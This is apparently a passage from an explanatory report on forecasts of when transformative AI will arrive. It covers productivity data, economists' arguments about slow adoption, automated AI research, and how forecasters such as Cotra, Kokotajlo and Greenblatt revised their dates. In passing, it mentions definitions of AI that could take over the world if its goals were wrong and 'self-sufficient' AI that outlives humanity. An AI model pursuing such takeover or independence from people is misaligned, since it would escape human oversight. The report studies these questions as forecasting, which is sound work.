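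The Canadian result matters because many firms cut hiring for other reasons during these years. The American and French comparisons between occupations only partly deal with this problem, since technology firms had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but this is weak evidence about TAI because firms can stop hiring junior staff without producing more.

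### How much would output have to rise?

Explosive growth usually means growth of 30% a year, which doubles an economy in about two years and eight months. American GDP grew by about 2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and at that rate it doubles in 35 years. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the Stanford economists, estimated in the Financial Times in February 2026 that output per hour had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. If AI caused all of the speedup, it added 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. One year of faster growth is weak evidence of a new trend, and most other estimates of AI's contribution are lower.

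GDP figures can also make AI look more productive than it is. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone gets useful work out of it.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT used a simple method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. He estimated that within ten years firms could profitably use AI for 4.6% of all work and cut the cost of that work by 14.4%, which gives a total saving of about 0.7% over the decade.

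His inputs came from studies of much weaker models, so they are now probably too low. The table shows what his method gives with larger values, assuming that the economy uses what it saves to produce more of the same mix of goods and that the change takes ten years.

| Share of work affected | Saving on that work | Total rise in output | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
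| 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 426% | 18% |

Even if AI cut the cost of 90% of all work by 90% within ten years, growth would stay below 30% a year. Firms can therefore adopt AI quickly and widely without causing explosive growth. Growth in the third row would still be more than double the current rate, but it would last only until every firm had adopted AI.

Those who expect explosive growth rely on a feedback loop that this method leaves out. If AI can replace workers completely, an economy can build more AI workers and use their output to build still more. If AI can also do research, it keeps finding cheaper ways to produce everything, including itself. Karnofsky's forecast depends on AI doing nearly all research work, so the mistakes of judgement in Epoch AI's trial are more relevant to it than the number of firms that subscribe to a chatbot.

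### Why might the effects stay small?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models can't learn on the job, an ability that makes people valuable at work. He had tried using them to edit transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. They did each task passably, but he couldn't teach them to do it better because his corrections didn't carry over to the next session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, and said that no set of instructions would produce a good player.

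Developers can partly work around this by giving a model notes from earlier sessions, or by training it further on a company's data. Patel doubted that notes could hold what an employee picks up in six months. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person. He thought such AI would change the economy very quickly, because copies of one model could work in every job and share what they learned.

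Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on how slowly people and organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adoption throughout the economy. Their main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around the production line, retrained their workers and changed how they managed them. These changes took about 40 years.

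They also warn against confusing the number of people who use AI with how much they use it. By 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves 25% of the time in those hours, as they assume, it raises output by less than one percentage point. Gallup's 2026 figures show the same pattern, with more than three times as many occasional and regular users as daily ones.

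These two explanations conflict. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for what models can't do. He argued that hiring is risky because new employees need months of training and may leave. A model as good as an employee could read all of the company's documents in minutes and would never resign, so firms should adopt it faster than they hire people.

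The price of AI supports Patel. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of Fable 5.2's output, so text produced at the speed of human speech costs about 65 cents an hour. Even if the model used 20 times as many tokens to reason before answering, it would cost about $13 an hour. With a saving that large, the main reason AI hasn't replaced more workers is probably that somebody still has to specify the work and check it, not that managers are reluctant.

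Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument than Patel about fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a person to be responsible. A hospital won't replace its doctors within a year of an AI model doing well on a test. Their argument implies that change in these fields will be slow even if models become fully reliable, whereas Patel's implies that it will be rapid once models can learn.

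### Could AI research be automated first?

People who expect TAI soon reply to both arguments by saying that AI companies could automate their own research first. These companies don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI, because their own researchers build the models, know how to use them, and need nobody's permission to reorganise their work. Automated research could then produce much better models, including ones that learn on the job, while the rest of the economy looked almost unchanged. In that case, adoption in 2026 would be a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy in 2036.

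There is some evidence that AI is speeding up this work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suit AI, which is the problem that spoiled METR's earlier trial.

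The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. Making a program run faster is also the kind of work that suits AI best, because timing the program immediately shows whether it worked. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, which is closer to the tasks on which models failed Epoch AI's standard. Doing one part of research 1.8 times as fast speeds up the whole by much less, for the same reason that more code doesn't lead to many more releases.

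According to METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The best evidence is also secret. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that could help other developers move faster. If AI begins to transform research, AI companies will have a strong motive to hide how.

AI may automate research before it accelerates economic growth, which is a good reason not to treat low growth in 2026 as evidence against TAI. This possibility doesn't support TAI either, because the economy would look the same today if AI were never going to automate research. Anyone who relies on this argument should be able to name something they expect to see before growth accelerates.

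### What should each side expect by 2030?

GDP growth through 2030 will probably not show whether transformative AI (TAI) will arrive by 2036. If growth doubled every two years to reach 32% a year in 2036, it would still be only 2% in 2028 and 4% in 2030. A faster acceleration to 32% would start even later. Ordinary growth until 2030 should therefore lower the chance of TAI by 2036 only a little. Growth above 5% would raise it a lot, unless the economy was recovering from a recession.

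AI companies' revenue should be more informative. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling every year from $20 billion at the end of 2025, it would equal 1% of American GDP by the middle of 2028 and 10% in the second half of 2030. Revenue near that path would mean that customers were replacing a large amount of paid work with AI. If the whole industry's revenue levelled off at a few hundred billion dollars a year, AI's effect on the economy would look more like that of cloud computing than that of the Industrial Revolution.

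Tests of whole jobs could help decide between Patel's explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's. A useful test would keep an AI in one job for six months, with a manager's feedback, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If models still failed that test in 2030, Patel would have been right about what they lack. If they passed it and firms kept hiring people for the same work at many times the price, slow diffusion would be the better explanation.

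The most direct sign of the kind of transformative AI Karnofsky forecast would be faster progress in AI itself. If AI is taking over research, algorithms should improve much faster than threefold a year, the standard estimate, without a matching increase in chips or staff. Existing estimates of that rate are so uncertain that only a very large change would show up in them.

If AI does nearly all the daily work of researchers at AI companies by 2030 but models improve no faster than before, that would suggest that something other than researchers' time, such as chips for experiments, limits progress. This would be stronger evidence against explosive growth than slow adoption by other firms, however widespread, because AI is supposed to automate research first at the companies that build it.

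## How have forecasters changed their dates since 2021, and why?

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her figure for 2036 was more than three times the 10% minimum Karnofsky gave in 2021.

| TAI by | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
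| 2030 | 8% | 15% | 2.0 |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 |

The last column measures how far she moved. For 2036, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx 3$$

Cotra took this to mean that everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times more likely if TAI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. That is fairly modest evidence. Seeing a coin land heads twice is somewhat stronger evidence that it is two-headed rather than fair, because two heads in a row are four times more likely with a two-headed coin.

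### Why did Cotra move her dates?

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research and engineering, because those systems could then build the ones that automate science. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field move ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. So part of the ten-year move in her median came from a change in the event she was forecasting.

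She had also decided that long training horizons might be unnecessary. She concluded that an AI could speed up AI research without being able to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, since programming offers huge amounts of data and most of a programmer's reasoning ends up in the code. A biology paper, by contrast, leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. She had still seen little evidence since 2020 that developers could cheaply train a model to learn as efficiently as a person.

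She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as a language model of roughly the brain's size with a horizon of one second. That is about a thirtieth of the median for her short-horizon anchor, so it lowers the requirement from 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. Assuming the standard rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4 came within a factor of three of that requirement in 2025.

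Her other reasons mattered less. She expected profitable AI to attract more research money and to automate parts of the research, as in Davidson's takeoff model. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. Finally, she raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 tenfold. Effective compute in her model grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so this correction brings the dates forward by roughly two and a half years.

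Of these reasons, only continued scaling and the benchmark scores were developments since 2020, and she ranked both low. The rest came from rethinking what TAI requires or correcting her inputs. She moved her dates in what now looks like the right direction, but she didn't list faster algorithmic progress as a reason, although a reader asked her about it in the comments. Underestimating that progress now looks like her largest error.

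But some evidence favored later dates. The Chinchilla results implied that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed, and she was surprised that companies hadn't turned language models into more useful products, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping.

Another reader objected that the lower bar helps only if researchers' time limits AI progress. The record scores on MATH and MMLU had come from fairly ordinary methods and enormous computation, so replacing the researchers might not have produced them much sooner. Nobody has settled this objection, and it applies to every later forecast that relies on automated AI research.

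Readers also noticed that Cotra's probability of TAI rose by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by only one point a year after that. Cotra answered that spending on training was growing very fast and couldn't keep growing that way for long unless it produced TAI. She had given TAI a 10% chance of arriving by around 2026, and that year is ending without it. If nobody had learned anything else since 2022, the same forecast would now have a median of about 2045.

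### The 2023 debate about remote work

In 2023 Cotra compared forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. They used a more precise event, the point when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was four years away (2027), Cotra's 13 (2036) and Erdil's 40 (2063).

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Cotra's compute model, but Kokotajlo thought TAI needed a few orders of magnitude less computation because nearly all the training could use quick feedback. He suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If a moment is one second, the predictions contain 10¹⁴ seconds of experience. The long tasks add at most the same amount, so they at most double the computation. Giving all 100 trillion data points Cotra's medium horizon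 of nine hours would take more than 30,000 times as much computation as the one-second predictions alone.

By then Cotra agreed that language models plus a lot of tinkering were the most likely route to transformative AI. She expected the tinkering to take longer, since models still learned poorly from examples given to them during use and it was easy to make them fail. The products of 2023 were about what she had expected to see in 2021. Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong to assume some company would always take the fastest route, but he thought this made a difference of only a few years.

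They also disagreed about whether TAI would arrive while companies could still scale up just by buying more of the chips already being made. Kokotajlo thought it probably would, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive later.

Erdil's much later date came mostly from doubt about the whole compute-based approach. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and think a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. In that case, he expected to agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would fall back on much longer timescales. Giving Cotra's 50% for 2036 half weight contributes 25%, and the other half of his forecast added little for decades. His doubt about the compute models could therefore account for most of the 27 years between their dates.

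### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate programming and then the rest of AI research within a year. According to AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with co-author Eli Lifland, the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they finished.

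Other forecasters gave later dates that year too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought it plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning so much that models would soon complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that task time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, which was faster than before but did not include a very large jump. He cut his probability that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability that it could do so by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

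Greenblatt expected horizons to keep doubling every 170 days and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. That implies a horizon of about five hours in February 2026, the month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 14.5 hours. METR's interval was wide, but even its lower end of six hours was above his forecast. At least on this measure, his reason for expecting slower progress had stopped holding after about half a year.

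The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates for an "automated coder" forward again, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

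Kokotajlo had made two main changes. He now thought task time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and he lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. As a rough calculation, if the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12 doublings. The faster rate brings the date about 18 months closer, and the lower requirement brings it another six months closer. His full model is more complicated, and his date moved by about 18 months in total. This revision rested mostly on new measurements, unlike Cotra's in 2022.

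Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the same reversal more broadly in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). He says that his own dates moved earlier by about a year in the first half of 2026, and that this was typical of the forecasters he reads. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year before he expected, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May. In January he called fully automated AI research "imaginable" by 2028, and by July he thought it plausible.

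Wiblin treated AI's mathematical discoveries as ambiguous evidence because there had been so few. Hundreds more followed in the autumn, but he had already said he would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics. He was more interested in whether it could run a shop or a café, which it still did poorly.

Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her 2020 report, also came to think TAI could arrive sooner. Wiblin quotes him writing in March 2026 that TAI within one to four years was "consistent with existing trends", and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against its coming soon.

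### Can coding speed predict the date?

In August the AI Futures Project added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If it doubles every *T* months, the time left is

$$T \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{uplift needed} - 1}{\text{uplift now} - 1}\right)$$

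Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled programmers' speed at AI companies, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, and that the doubling time, *T*, is five months. On those guesses, the automated coder is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, away and would arrive in May 2028. If the current speedup is only 1.2-fold, the top of the range he took from METR's trial, the date becomes May 2029. If the speedup is twofold but *T* is ten months, the date becomes early 2030.

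His estimate of *T* relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. METR's 2025 trial showed that such self-reports can be badly inflated. The project replies that a constant bias wouldn't produce such a steep rise, which is a fair defence of the growth rate but doesn't establish the starting level.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of the uplift method before setting his own inputs, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, up from about 65% in February.

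The August update also clarified that its dates are based on companies moving as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training that autumn, and governments could impose much longer delays. A forecast of what will actually happen should therefore give later dates.

### How far apart are forecasts of the same event?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing forecasts of different events, so the table groups them. Dates without a percentage are medians.

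| Event | Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Automated coding | Lifland | April 2026 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coding | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030 |
| Automated AI research | Kokotajlo | July 2026 | end of 2028 |
| Automated AI research | Greenblatt | 2025 | 45% by start of 2033 |
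| Nearly all cognitive or remote work | Kokotajlo | 2026 | 2030 |
| Nearly all cognitive or remote work | Cotra | 2023 | 2036 |
| Nearly all cognitive or remote work | Erdil | 2025 | 2045 |
| Nearly all cognitive or remote work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | spring 2026 | late 2050s |
| TAI | Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 |
| TAI | Cotra | 2022 | 2040 |
| TAI | Toby Ord | 2026 | 2038 |

Kokotajlo's date for automated AI research comes from an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). His date for cognitive work and Erdil's date of 2045 come from *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought.

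Kokotajlo and his colleague Lifland use the same model but disagree by two years about when coding will be automated. Part of the gap comes from the numbers they put into the model. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest factor outside the model was a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents will lead to automated coding. Their disagreement about what happens afterwards is easier to explain. Kokotajlo expects AI to improve faster at choosing which experiments to run, and replacing his value for this with Lifland's lengthens the path from automated coding to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

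Forecasters also disagree about how long it will take to get from automated coding to automated AI research. Kokotajlo expects it to happen within months. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that it might take two years to get from reliable success on month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering, and then another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research.

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts of when AI can replace remote workers has narrowed from 36 years to about 15, as Kokotajlo's date has moved later and Erdil's earlier. The real gap is slightly larger, because Kokotajlo's 2030 date is for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder than replacing remote workers.

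The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is further away still, even on near-term events. When its spring survey opened, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert expected this in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply or given it little weight.

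Forecasts of economic change differ most from forecasts of AI's abilities. Early in 2026, the median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year among each of five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The experts among them expected only about 4% even if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Ord's definition of TAI requires AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. He gives a 50% chance of such AI by 2038.

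Scott Alexander offers one explanation of how AI could become very capable early while the economy changes slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so in most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI arrives while firms are still adopting human-level AI.

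Cotra has since joined METR, and her latest forecasts are for more extreme events. At the start of 2026 she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outdo the world's leading expert in every field. Neither had visibly happened by early December. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate "self-sufficient" AI, which could maintain itself and keep multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks it could come quite soon, while Lee thinks it may never come.

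Medians also make these forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Ord points out that Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then and a 10% chance of its arriving after about 2050. Ord's own 80% range for TAI runs from three years to 100. Someone with either forecast need not be very surprised if 2035 passes without TAI.

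Wiblin traces the remaining disagreement mostly to questions that nobody has answered:

- How many of a researcher's skills does AI need before it can improve itself without help?
- Do current methods leave out something essential, such as learning from few examples or having original ideas?
- Does training on tasks that a computer can check also improve work that it can't?
- Would automated researchers achieve much without more chips for their experiments?

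### Did social pressure move the dates?

Cotra wrote in 2022 that bias might have affected how she revised her own dates. She had a motive to change her mind too slowly, since a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. But most of her friends and colleagues already believed in early dates, and those dates also justified their choice of career. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and rarely that they were too early, though she thought almost everyone outside her circle would have called them too early. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI developed quickly.

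That could have biased her even if every argument she heard was sound, because she heard them mainly from one side. Her two most important reasons came partly from discussions with Christiano, Kokotajlo and the researcher Carl Shulman. Both were judgements about what TAI requires, which are much harder to check than a benchmark score. So a social explanation is more plausible for her 2022 revision than for the changes of 2026.

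Company incentives could matter too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A chief executive who needs tens of billions of dollars has an obvious reason to give an early date. In its April update, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to similar predictions from company researchers. But Amodei was one of the friends whose views informed Karnofsky's estimate in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

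Forecasters also influence one another's estimates. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions, so the AI Futures Project's dates are not fully independent of Greenblatt's.

However, people with different views and incentives have also moved to earlier dates. Erdil's median moved 18 years earlier. According to Ord, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. Five of those 45 years had simply passed, so the forecast date itself moved about 40 years earlier. AI researchers also gave earlier dates after 2022. It is also hard to attribute the later dates given in 2025 to pressure from a group that favoured early ones.

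Cotra's short-term forecasts have been both too high and too low, so they don't look like simple enthusiasm either. She overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark in 2025, as someone surrounded by optimists might, but she underestimated revenue. She predicted $17 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that December, and the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion, but by July Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion.

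Published dates also depend on who chooses to make forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants in the 2025 benchmark survey as mostly junior people with fairly early dates. People who expect little from AI have less reason to enter such a survey or to publish a new forecast every few months. This probably makes published dates earlier than those of equally informed people who don't publish, but it can't explain why Cotra, Christiano and Erdil each changed their own dates.
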